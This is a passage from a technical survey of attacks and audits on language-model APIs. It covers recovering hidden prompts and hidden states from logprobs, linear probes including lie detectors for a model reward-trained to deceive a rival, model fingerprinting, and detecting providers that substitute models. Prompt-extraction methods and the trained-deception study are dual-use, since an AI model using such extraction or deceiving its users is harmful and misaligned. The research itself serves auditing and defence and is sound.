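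OpenAI's newer models support logprobs inconsistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers quote a GPT-5 series error message that reasoning models don't support logprobs. But GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 did return some, at least with reasoning turned off. In one developer's tests, GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per position, while asking GPT-5.2 for two or more caused a server error. The documentation for a third-party routing tool, *openai chat completions*, lists both logit bias and logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. The forum tests contradict the logprobs entry, so the documentation isn't a reliable guide.

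Without logit bias, even 20 logprobs per position are far too few for PILS. They also belong to different tokens at each position, whereas PILS needs the same tokens throughout.

The attacker also has to resume the reply partway through. Suppose the reply begins "The rise of". To measure an unlikely token at the fourth position, the attacker needs the model to start from those three words, because applying the bias from the beginning may change the first word and everything after it. Starting partway is easy with an interface that continues any text, but a chat interface may not let users supply the beginning of the model's reply. The reply must also be the same each time, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee this even when the user fixes the random seed.

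PILS would be more practical against a service that runs a public model with a secret prompt. The attacker could train the inverter on a private copy of the model and use the API only to collect the logprobs for the secret prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Qwen and DeepSeek publish model weights and also run public web services. But PILS wouldn't work on a typical chat website, because it needs logprobs and the site shows only text.

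### Inverters that need only text

Later methods have tried to avoid using logprobs. Ye and colleagues train an encoder to turn a reply into vectors, which the unchanged target model then decodes into the prompt. This requires the model's weights, but only the text of its replies to the hidden prompt. Across nine datasets, the method beat earlier ones by an average of 4.77 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of matching words and phrases. Ye and colleagues compared it with output2prompt and the single-step method, but not with PILS.

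Suhail and colleagues object that methods such as PILS aren't truly black-box, because they need the model's probabilities. Their own inverter is a new model trained to predict the previous token instead of the next one. To create its training data, they start the target model from every token in its vocabulary, let it generate up to 256 tokens, and reverse the results. After further training on 400 real prompts and their replies, the inverter can generate the prompt backwards from a single reply.

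On 100 test prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, they report an exact-match score of 64.8%, compared with 25.4% for output2prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the score was only 17%. PILS scored 51.1% on Llama 2 Chat, but on different prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The reported average token F1 scores, 63.6 for Qwen and 12 for Llama 2, are lower than the exact-match rates. This shouldn't be possible under the usual definitions, because a prompt recovered exactly has an F1 of 100, so at least one of the measures must be defined differently. The advantage over output2prompt on Qwen is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on this difference, but the exact recovery rates are less certain.

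### Exact recovery from hidden states

Methods that use a model's hidden states can recover a prompt more precisely than any of these inverters. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes SipIt, which reconstructs a prompt token by token from the hidden states at one layer, without training an inverter. The paper contrasts SipIt with PILS, which usually recovers prompts only approximately and takes a lot of compute to train. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also recovered prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states and concluded that those states are as sensitive as the text itself.

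PILS also recovers last-layer states, but these methods can't use them directly. The methods take the states at the prompt's own tokens and use the model's weights to search for text that matches. PILS recovers only the states that produce the reply, and in unknown coordinates. An attacker who knew the weights could convert the coordinates, but would still lack the states at every token before the reply except the last.

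## Probing hidden states recovered from logits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the vectors, and fit one weight for each vector entry. This normally requires access to the model's internals. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) say in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that their probing results therefore apply directly only to open-weight models.

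PILS recovers a model's final hidden states from logprobs, in unknown coordinates, and an outsider could in principle train probes on them. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a closed production model, but the mathematics is simple, and experiments on open models give a fair idea of how much the last layer would reveal.

### Why the unknown coordinates don't matter

Let u be the recovered vector, which contains the log-ratios of d chosen tokens to a reference token. As Nazir and colleagues proved, u = A·h, where the matrix A depends only on W and the choice of tokens. A probe on the hidden state computes a score w·h + b and predicts "yes" if it is positive. If A has an inverse, then h = A⁻¹u, so

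w·h + b = w′·u + b, where w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

Every probe on h therefore has a counterpart on u that exactly matches its score on every text. The outsider doesn't need to know A, because they can find w′ directly by training on labelled examples of u.

In the four-token toy model, with token 4 as the reference, the log-ratios for tokens 1 and 2 are 2h_1 and h_1 + h_2. Suppose h_2 is positive when the model is about to refuse a request and negative otherwise. A probe on the hidden state would use the weights (0, 1), and the equivalent probe on the recovered vector would use (−0.5, 1).

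| Prompt | Hidden state h | Score h_2 | Recovered vector u | Score u_2 − u_1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | (4, 3) | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | (2, −1) | −1 | (4, 1) | −1 |

Every linear probe on the logits is also a linear probe on the hidden state h. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) writes a property that is linearly readable from the logits Wh as φ·(Wh), where φ has one weight per token. This equals (Wᵀφ)·h, which is a linear probe on h with weights Wᵀφ.

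### What breaks the equivalence

Recovered vectors contain errors, which inverting the matrix A can magnify. Suppose the toy model has a fifth token with the row (0, 0.01), and the outsider chooses tokens 1 and 5. The log-ratios are now 2h_1 and h_1 + 0.01h_2. The matrix A still has an inverse, but prompts A and C give (4, 2.01) and (4, 1.99), so an error of 0.02 is enough to make one look like the other. Rounding logits to bfloat16 often causes errors that large.

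The condition number of A, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures this danger. It is 2.6 for tokens 1 and 2 but 250 for tokens 1 and 5. Using more than d tokens and repeating the measurements both help. But no choice of tokens lets us accurately recover the component of h along a direction that hardly changes any logit.

Regularisation is a subtler problem. Training usually penalises large weights, most often by the sum of their squares, and changing coordinates changes the weights. The refusal probe's squared weights sum to 1 on the hidden state and 1.25 on the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 2. On the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 5, its weights are (−50, 100) and their squares sum to 12,500, so the penalty would push training away from this probe even if the data had no errors.

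This matters most when there are few labelled texts. A probe on 4,096 entries can normally fit any labels on up to 4,097 texts perfectly, so the penalty determines which of many perfect probes training produces.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) rescales each entry to have the same spread. This doesn't solve the problem, because A also mixes the entries. Whitening, a linear map that makes the entries uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, does solve it in exact arithmetic. Whitened versions of u and h differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the sum of squared weights. However, whitening magnifies the noise in weak directions, and estimating the map takes more than d texts, though these don't need labels.

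Some information about h may also be missing from u. If the toy model had a third hidden entry and every row of W ended in 1, changing h_3 would add the same amount to every logit. Softmax would cancel this shift, so A would have no inverse and no probe on u could recover h_3. If the columns of W are independent, at most one direction of h can be lost this way. Chen and Gong's rounding method could recover it from an API that met their conditions.

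The final normalisation also removes the length of its input vector. Root-mean-square normalisation only rescales the entries, so if a probe on the input vector has b = 0, a probe on h can reproduce all of that probe's yes-or-no predictions. If b isn't zero, the matching cutoff on h changes with the missing length, so a probe on h with a fixed cutoff can't always reproduce them.

### What an outsider can't reach

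Even perfect recovery gives only the final layer's state, and only at positions where the API returns logprobs. These are usually the positions that produce the reply, starting with the last token of the prompt. An outsider could get the state at an earlier position by sending a prompt that ends there, because the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. A chat interface makes this harder by adding its own tokens after the user's message.

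The outsider also can't edit the hidden state. Researchers with a model's weights can add a probe's direction to the state and check whether the model's behavior changes, which helps show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The outsider can apply a logit bias, but this changes the scores only after the model has computed h.

With the access OpenAI offered in early 2024, recovering one hidden state of size 4,096 would take about 1,024 calls using the reference-token method, so 5,000 labelled prompts would take about 5.1 million calls. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's prices, those calls would cost about $26 if the prompts were very short.

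### The last layer compared with the middle

Probes often work best in the middle of a network. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that for text classification and similar tasks, some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) found a smaller difference in nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Using a layer 60% of the way through instead of the last changed the average accuracy across 24 classification tasks by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Choosing both the best layer and the best component within it gained 2.0 to 4.1 points.

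Studies of truthfulness also tended to find that middle layers work best. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes that classify statements as true or false were most accurate in the middle layers for every model and dataset. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), detection for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at layer 16 of 32. For Qwen2.5-7B, it peaked at 86.7% at layer 20 and was still 84.8% at layer 26. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) selected layers between 18 and 36 for ten detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers.

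These preferences don't mean the information is gone by the last layer. The table compares probe accuracy at a middle layer and at the last layer in two experiments. Long and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true, and trained probes to predict the answer the prompt told the model to give. Karim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B texts that assigned words to keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", and asked for one of the words after a long distraction. They then trained probes to find the correct word when the model had chosen a wrong one.

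| Prediction | Probe | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer, truthful prompt | logistic regression | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama's answer, truthful prompt | TTPD | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Llama's answer, deceptive prompt | logistic regression | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen's correct word after an error | linear probe | 8.3% | 73.9% |

TTPD fits a single direction for truth while accounting for whether a statement contains "not". It lost only one point at the last layer, so most of the 13-point fall for logistic regression must come from how that probe was fitted. Some of the fall may also be due to chance, because the logistic regression results varied by about 5 points between test splits.

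The best layer to probe depends on the property being probed. In Karim and colleagues' task, where guessing would be right about 2% of the time, the correct word was hardly readable until late in the network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the best layer differed even between kinds of true-or-false question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which probed Qwen3-1.7B, probes in the middle of the network best predicted whether an answer was correct, while probes at the deepest layer best distinguished refusals from wrong answers.

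An insider can also combine layers, which an outsider with only the last layer can't do. *HalluTracer* (2026) averages truthfulness probes over the whole network, and this beat probing the single layer chosen during training in all 18 conditions tested, by 0.55 to 5.15 points.

### Detecting lies from the last layer

A model trained to deceive shows a more serious risk of relying on the last layer. In Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the prompt contains a secret bit, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time, then trained probes to recover the true bit.

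At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5, so this probe ranked almost every such pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give. The probe can therefore fit its labels by detecting either one, and its results with the rival suggest that it detected the answer. At earlier layers, a probe trained only on honest conversations also reached 1.000. An insider could avoid the problem by using one of those layers, but an outsider would need labelled examples of the model lying, which may not exist if nobody has caught it lying yet.

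The perfect score comes from an easy test, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. When models had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the corresponding probes still reached 1.000 in deep layers of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.87 and 0.96 at the last layer. The prompt in these harder tests told the models to lie to the rival, but they didn't do so reliably. In one test each, the Gemma model lied to the rival 55% of the time and the Qwen model 64%. Reward training didn't produce a model that lied reliably either.

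Jayabahu also tested whether the probe's direction controlled the answers. Adding that direction to the hidden states of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A probe can therefore predict the truth perfectly without being useful for changing the model's behavior. An outsider couldn't run this test, because it requires changing the model's hidden states.

Another experiment used 14 versions of the system prompt with Llama 3.1 8B. Training a new last-layer probe for each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000. An outsider could also use a fixed probe to compare prompts, as long as the chosen tokens and W stayed the same. If the provider changed W, A would change too, and the old probe's weights would no longer apply.

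### What the top logits reveal about an image

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested how much information remains in a model's most likely tokens. They asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, with instructions to reply in one word. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image directly from the logits for that word, without reconstructing h.

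The models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. One set of images contained 2,400 artificial scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the other contained ordinary photographs. The probes predicted three kinds of information:

- the type and strength of any noise or blur added to the image, which could change the model's answer
- properties of the object in the question, such as its colour, material, size and position
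- properties of the background, such as the number of other objects or whether a photograph contained a person

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the top logits with two sources of information that require access to the model's internals. One was the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, taken at whichever layer worked best. The other was a tuned lens, which uses a learned map to turn each layer's vector into the logits the model would give if it stopped there. Tracking the logits for "Yes" and "No" through L layers (L was between 33 and 41) gives 2L numbers, so they compared these with the top 2L final logits.

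Their top logits differ from what an API returns, because they chose the tokens that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training data and used the same tokens for every image. To simulate an API, they kept only the 20 highest logits for each query and set the chosen tokens' other logits to the lowest of those 20.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-11B on the artificial scenes. The first four columns show accuracy, averaged over the possible values of each property. The last shows the average error in the number of background objects.

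| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Tuned lens, "Yes" and "No" | 66% | 100% | 66% | 73% | 1.32 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Top 2L logits | 75% | 98% | 65% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Top 15L logits | 78% | 100% | 76% | 81% | 0.88 |
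| Simulated top-20 API, 2L tokens | 33% | 59% | 59% | 66% | 1.60 |
| Simulated top-20 API, 15L tokens | 36% | 62% | 60% | 66% | 1.59 |

The top two logits contain little beyond the answer and how noisy the image is. About 500 to 600 logits (15L) are nearly as informative as the best layer. Probes on these logits also predicted properties that the question never mentions, such as a cylinder's size when the question asks only about its colour and shape, but less accurately than the mentioned properties.

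With the same number of inputs, the top logits and the tuned lens gave similar results for the object in the question. Results for the background were less consistent. On photographs, a probe on Qwen's top 2L logits detected whether a person was present with 73% accuracy, compared with 75% for a linear probe on the tuned lens. A small neural network on the tuned lens reached 90%.

The simulated API revealed much less. Colour accuracy with 15L tokens ranged from 36% to 56% across the three models, well above chance but far below the 78% to 85% from the full logits. For two of the four background properties (colour, size, material and shape), the probes did no better than chance in any model. They detected an unmentioned person in a photograph only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

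In tests on two properties of the artificial scenes, probes beat chance after training on just 100 queries, even when only 20 logits were visible per query. Gains from adding queries began to level off at around 5,000.

Someone who uploads an image can usually see what is in it, so these probes would reveal something new only if the image or part of the prompt were hidden from the person reading the logits. The simulation also used logits, whereas commercial APIs return logprobs, which don't include the additive constant shared by all the logits.

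The experiment is still encouraging for an outsider who wants to probe hidden states. Each logit is a linear function of h, so a few hundred fixed logits cover only a small part of a 4,096-dimensional state, yet they were enough for most of these properties. With the top-5 access of early 2024, measuring 2L chosen tokens would take about 20 calls per prompt instead of 1,024. The outsider is limited to the last layer, but that may not matter much for such properties, because Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the last layer's hidden states were usually about as informative as the best layer's.

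### Classifiers for closed models

The closest published work on a production model also uses the returned logprobs directly. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict whether GPT-4.1's answers were correct. For each token of an answer, the transformer receives the ten most likely candidates and their logprobs.

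Earlier detectors used the probabilities but not the tokens they belonged to, so they couldn't distinguish probability split between "big" and "small" from probability split between "big" and "huge". Including the tokens raised the average AUROC on three sets of questions from 67.4% to 71.8%. AUROC rose by 8.1 points on one set and 5.9 on another, but fell by 0.7 on the third.

The low-rank structure of the logits gives one reason why the tokens should matter. The gap between two logprobs is a linear function of the hidden state h, and that function depends on the two tokens. The probabilities alone therefore don't identify which direction of h each gap measures. Even with the tokens, ten logprobs give only nine independent gaps, so the detector has far less information than a probe on the whole state. The detector's labels are also imperfect, because an answer counted as correct whenever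 it contained the reference answer's text.

Another substitute for hidden states is the model's answers to follow-up questions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes asking the model a set of yes-or-no questions about each of its answers and recording the probability of "yes" for each question. A linear classifier then uses these probabilities to predict, for example, whether the original answer was right. Whoever writes the questions chooses what each probability measures, and the method needs only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no".

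## Identifying a model and its updates from its output subspace

A model's output subspace depends only on its output matrix W, and two separately trained models almost never have the same one. Someone with a full list of logprobs can therefore check whether a particular model could have produced it, even without knowing the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the subspace as a linear signature to identify a model, and also to work out what a provider has changed.

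### Testing a single output

The auditor first needs a basis for the candidate model's subspace, either from a published W or from about d full outputs. Least squares then finds the combination of basis vectors closest to the new output. The difference between the two is the residual, whose length is near zero if the output lies in the subspace.

For prompts A and B, the four-token toy model had the centred outputs (1, 0, 2, −3) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). Suppose an API said to run this model returns logprobs with the centred values (1, 1, 1, −3). The closest combination of the two outputs is 0.8 times A's plus 0.2 times B's, or (0.6, 0.2, 1.8, −2.6). The residual is (0.4, 0.8, −0.8, −0.4), which has a length of about 1.26, so the toy model can't have produced the API's output. Prompt C's output is A's minus B's, so its residual is zero.

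The toy model's equation gives the same answer. For the suspicious output, y1 + 2·y2 − 2·y3 − y4 is 4 instead of 0. The residual is always at right angles to the subspace, so it is a multiple of the equation's coefficients, in this case 0.4 times them.

A chance match is much less likely for a real model. An output from OLMo 2 7B must satisfy 96,255 independent equations. Two random 4,096-dimensional subspaces of a 100,352-dimensional space would share only the zero vector, which gives every token the same probability. The toy model is too small to show this because any two planes in its three-dimensional space of centred outputs meet along a line.

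The auditor doesn't need every logprob. Normally d + 1 of them determine the rest, so each additional one is a check on the fit. The auditor also has to allow for rounding. By our earlier estimate of the error in bfloat16 logits, even a genuine output with logprobs for 100,000 tokens would have a residual of about 11.

Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Pythia 70M, which has saved copies (checkpoints) from throughout its training. They compared an output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 with the subspaces of several Pythia checkpoints. Only the step 120,000 checkpoint gave a low residual. Even the ones just before and after it didn't match, because every training step had changed W slightly.

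### Tests on fine-tuned models

*A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) uses the same idea to protect developers. In its scenario, someone takes a published model, perhaps fine-tunes it, and offers it through an API as their own. The original developer knows W and wants to prove where the model came from.

They used Google's Gemma, with a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000, and fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to the original. If the update applies to W, the new logits are

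(W + AB)h = Wh + A(Bh)

The second term is a combination of A's columns. If A has r columns, the updated model's outputs can add at most r directions to the original subspace, no matter how many prompts the auditor uses.

Yang and Wu measured both the average distance of 300 outputs from Gemma's subspace and the number of new directions in those outputs.

| Model behind the API | Distance | New directions |
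|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.00008 | 1 |
| LoRA on attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| LoRA on the output matrix | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| Gemma retrained with a new method | 550,000 | 300 |

The one new direction in the first two rows is the common shift, because Yang and Wu counted directions using probabilities without centring W. The distances are probably squared, since an ordinary distance of 550,000 would mean a typical logit was off by more than 1,000.

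Distance is a poor measure of how closely two models are related. The models with LoRA on the output matrix came directly from Gemma, yet they were further from its subspace than the retrained model. The number of new directions clearly separates the LoRA models from the retrained one. For the retrained model, every output added a direction until the total neared the hidden size, and 3,000 outputs added 2,052 directions.

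The LoRA updates had ranks of 16, 32 and 64, but even the largest added only about 10 to 21 directions besides the common shift. Yang and Wu think fine-tuning needs few directions, although some could also have been too weak to detect. They didn't test ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, which could add as many directions as training a separate model. The developer would then have no proof of copying.

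### Working out what changed

An auditor can collect outputs for the same prompts before and after a suspected update, then compare both the logits and the subspace. The second column of this table gives the interpretations Finlayson and colleagues proposed, and the third gives other possible causes.

| Observation | Proposed interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | no update | The change doesn't affect the tested prompts, or the provider sends them to the old model |
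| New logits, same subspace | new hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning | Numerical noise, a new temperature, or new layers beneath the same W |
| Low-rank change in the subspace | LoRA update | Edits to a few tokens' rows in W, a new output bias, or some corrupted outputs |
| Entirely new subspace | full fine-tuning | A different model, or the same model with W stored in a less precise format |

The second row covers a wide range of changes, because the test identifies only the output matrix and the rest of the network could be completely different. For example, Gharami and colleagues' copy of distilGPT-2 kept the original's output layer and therefore its subspace.

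It also covers many LoRA updates, because developers often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, which leaves W unchanged. The third row applies only when LoRA changes W itself.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested finding such updates by splitting the old and new outputs into hidden states, a shared W and a low-rank change. They didn't test this and left an efficient algorithm to future work. A simpler method is to add several hundred new outputs to a basis of the old subspace and measure how much the rank increases. A LoRA update of rank 16 raises the rank by at most 16, while an unrelated W raises it with every output. Yang and Wu's experiment supports this for an auditor who knows the old W. A customer would have to collect the old basis before the update, since the API won't provide it afterwards.

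*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) lists hidden system prompts among the changes that monitoring the subspace could reveal. But a prompt affects only the hidden state h, not the subspace, so the auditor would have to compare the logits themselves to notice a new prompt.

### Easy to forge and easy to lose

To forge a linear signature, a provider can run any model and replace each output with the closest point in the target model's subspace. In the toy example, the provider would return (0.6, 0.2, 1.8, −2.6) instead of (1, 1, 1, −3), and the residual would be zero. This change raises token 3's probability from 0.33 to 0.66. A real subspace has thousands of dimensions, though, so a forger has much more freedom to preserve the probabilities of likely tokens.

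In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues took pairs of models from a set of four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and moved one model's outputs into the other's subspace while keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible to the originals. A forger needs only a basis for the target subspace, which a customer can collect through any API that allows full lists of token probabilities to be recovered. A match therefore shows that whoever produced the output knew the subspace, but they may not have run the model. This weakness led researchers to look for signatures that are hard to forge.

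A model can lose its signature just as easily. Suppose fine-tuning changes token 3's row in the toy model from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1). For h = (2, 1), the left side of the equation becomes −0.2 and the residual is about 0.06. The model behaves almost as before, but its output no longer lies in the original subspace. Rounding might hide a change this small, but a provider could make a larger one.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore describe the test as one-sided. If a company breaks an open model's licence and uses the model unchanged, a match would reveal this, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model's name. But the company could avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that it hadn't used the model. Counting new directions would still reveal a low-rank change, but adding a little random noise to every entry of W would defeat that test too.

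Cai and colleagues called subspace checks impractical because no well-known provider offers full logprobs. None of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned more than 20 logprobs per token.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

An auditor who only wants to know whether something has changed doesn't need the subspace. Chauvin and colleagues send an API the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the 5 to 20 logprobs that come back. Their method, logprob tracking, compares two batches of such answers:

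1. Average each token's logprob within each batch. If a token is missing from an answer, use the lowest logprob in that answer.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.
3. Shuffle the answers between the batches many times and repeat the calculation. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the API has changed.

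For example, if one token's average moves from −0.41 to −0.45 and another's from −1.41 to −1.35, the overall difference is the average size of the two changes, 0.05. Shuffling shows whether the API's ordinary fluctuations could explain it.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for 1 to 512 steps, removed some of their weights, or added random noise. They compared logprob tracking with a multiple-choice algebra test and with model equality testing, which uses samples of text. The table shows how well each method distinguished altered models from the originals, and what using it to check GPT-4.1 every hour for a year would cost.

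| Method | Average AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods differ in accuracy by no more than the experiment's uncertainty, but their costs differ enormously. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. However, the price covers one query per hour, so collecting enough answers for a comparison takes many hours.

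All three methods performed poorly on LoRA updates. After one step, the LoRA update to a small Qwen model was about 3,000 times smaller than the update from ordinary fine-tuning, measured by the distance between the old and new weights. After 256 steps, it was still 250 times smaller. These updates changed only the attention layers, so a subspace test would not have detected them at any size.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of these affected models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

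The researchers could not confirm most of these changes. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the average logprob difference was above 1, a change in probability by a factor of about 2.7. The live results are therefore weak evidence of how often providers make small changes.

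The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, which could be new hardware, a new prompt or a new model. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and return saved logprobs, or refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Comparing samples of text

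Model equality testing works on any API that returns text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sample replies from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token. For instance, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" agree at two of three positions. If replies from the same source agree noticeably more than replies from different sources, the two models probably differ.

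With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. An endpoint counted as failing only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of its model. The most expensive test cost 93 cents. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that its co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI.

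This test compares the API with a trusted copy, so it can detect when a provider has served the wrong model from the beginning. Logprob tracking of a single API can detect only changes made after monitoring starts.

A dishonest provider can evade the test by using the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from its 8-bit version. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution no more often than it would raise false alarms. For smaller models, it detected substitution less than 20% of the time even without mixing, much less often than Gao and colleagues had found.

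### Newer audits of model substitution

Several methods from 2026 try to make text-only audits cheaper or harder to evade. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave two tokens tied for first place. The toy model has such a tie when h = (2, 0), because tokens 1 and 3 both have a logit of 2. Numerical noise then makes the API return either token, varying from one request to the next, even at a temperature of zero. If an update changes h to (2, 0.01), token 3 leads by 0.01, and the API always returns it if the noise is smaller than that.

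Checking five such prompts three times each gave an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The closest result from model equality testing was 0.88, at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. An API with perfectly repeatable answers would have no such prompts at a temperature of zero.

They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

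Resellers are a more obvious place to look for substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that 187 research papers had used them. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services by comparing their answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers.

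A drop in accuracy shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official model, but the cause could be a technical fault. So Zhang and colleagues count a result as evidence of substitution only if the endpoint's answers match a specific other model, and even then they don't consider it proof.

*KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge to compare a reseller's API with the official one. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test with 16 production endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

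Two other methods apply when a provider substitutes another model for only part of its traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks models for random outputs and uses a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will need. The same replies then help estimate what fraction of requests goes to another model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred queries to detect substitution that affected 10% of requests. The queries cost a matter of cents, and scoring the replies locally took a few minutes of GPU time. Their test also passed all 26 honest endpoints they tried. Model equality testing failed when 20% of requests were substituted, but the two results may not be comparable, since Cai and colleagues' substitute was an 8-bit copy of the same model, which is especially hard to detect.

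## The ellipsoid constraint as a signature that is hard to forge

Anyone who knows a model's output subspace can forge its linear signature. But nearly all current models normalise their final vector, which puts their logits on the surface of an ellipsoid (an ellipse in more dimensions) inside that subspace. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed this surface, which they call an ellipse, as a signature that is much harder to forge.

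### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Root-mean-square normalisation gives every vector length √d, so the vectors lie on a sphere. The learned multipliers, any learned constants and W then stretch, rotate and shift this sphere into an ellipsoid, which is the same for every prompt. Centring is linear, so the centred logprobs also lie on an ellipsoid.

The four-token toy model has had no normalisation so far. Suppose we add one without any learned numbers, so that every hidden state has length √2. The hidden states then lie on a circle, h_1² + h_2² = 2. The log-ratios of tokens 1 and 2 to token 4 are u_1 = 2h_1 and u_2 = h_1 + h_2. Solving these for h_1 and h_2 and substituting them into the circle's equation gives

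u_1²/2 − u_1·u_2 + u_2² = 2

This is an ellipse. The circle has a radius of 1.41, while the ellipse reaches 3.24 from its centre in its longest direction and 1.24 in its shortest.

Khilar points out that in a real model, too, normalisation adds a single quadratic equation to the linear ones. Logprobs from OLMo 2 7B already satisfy 96,255 linear equations, so one more equation hardly helps tell unrelated models apart. The ellipsoid is useful because it is harder to copy than the subspace.

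LayerNorm also removes a dimension, so when d = 3, its vectors lie on a circle instead of a sphere. The ellipsoid then has d − 1 dimensions, and a learned constant can move it away from the origin.

### Checking an output

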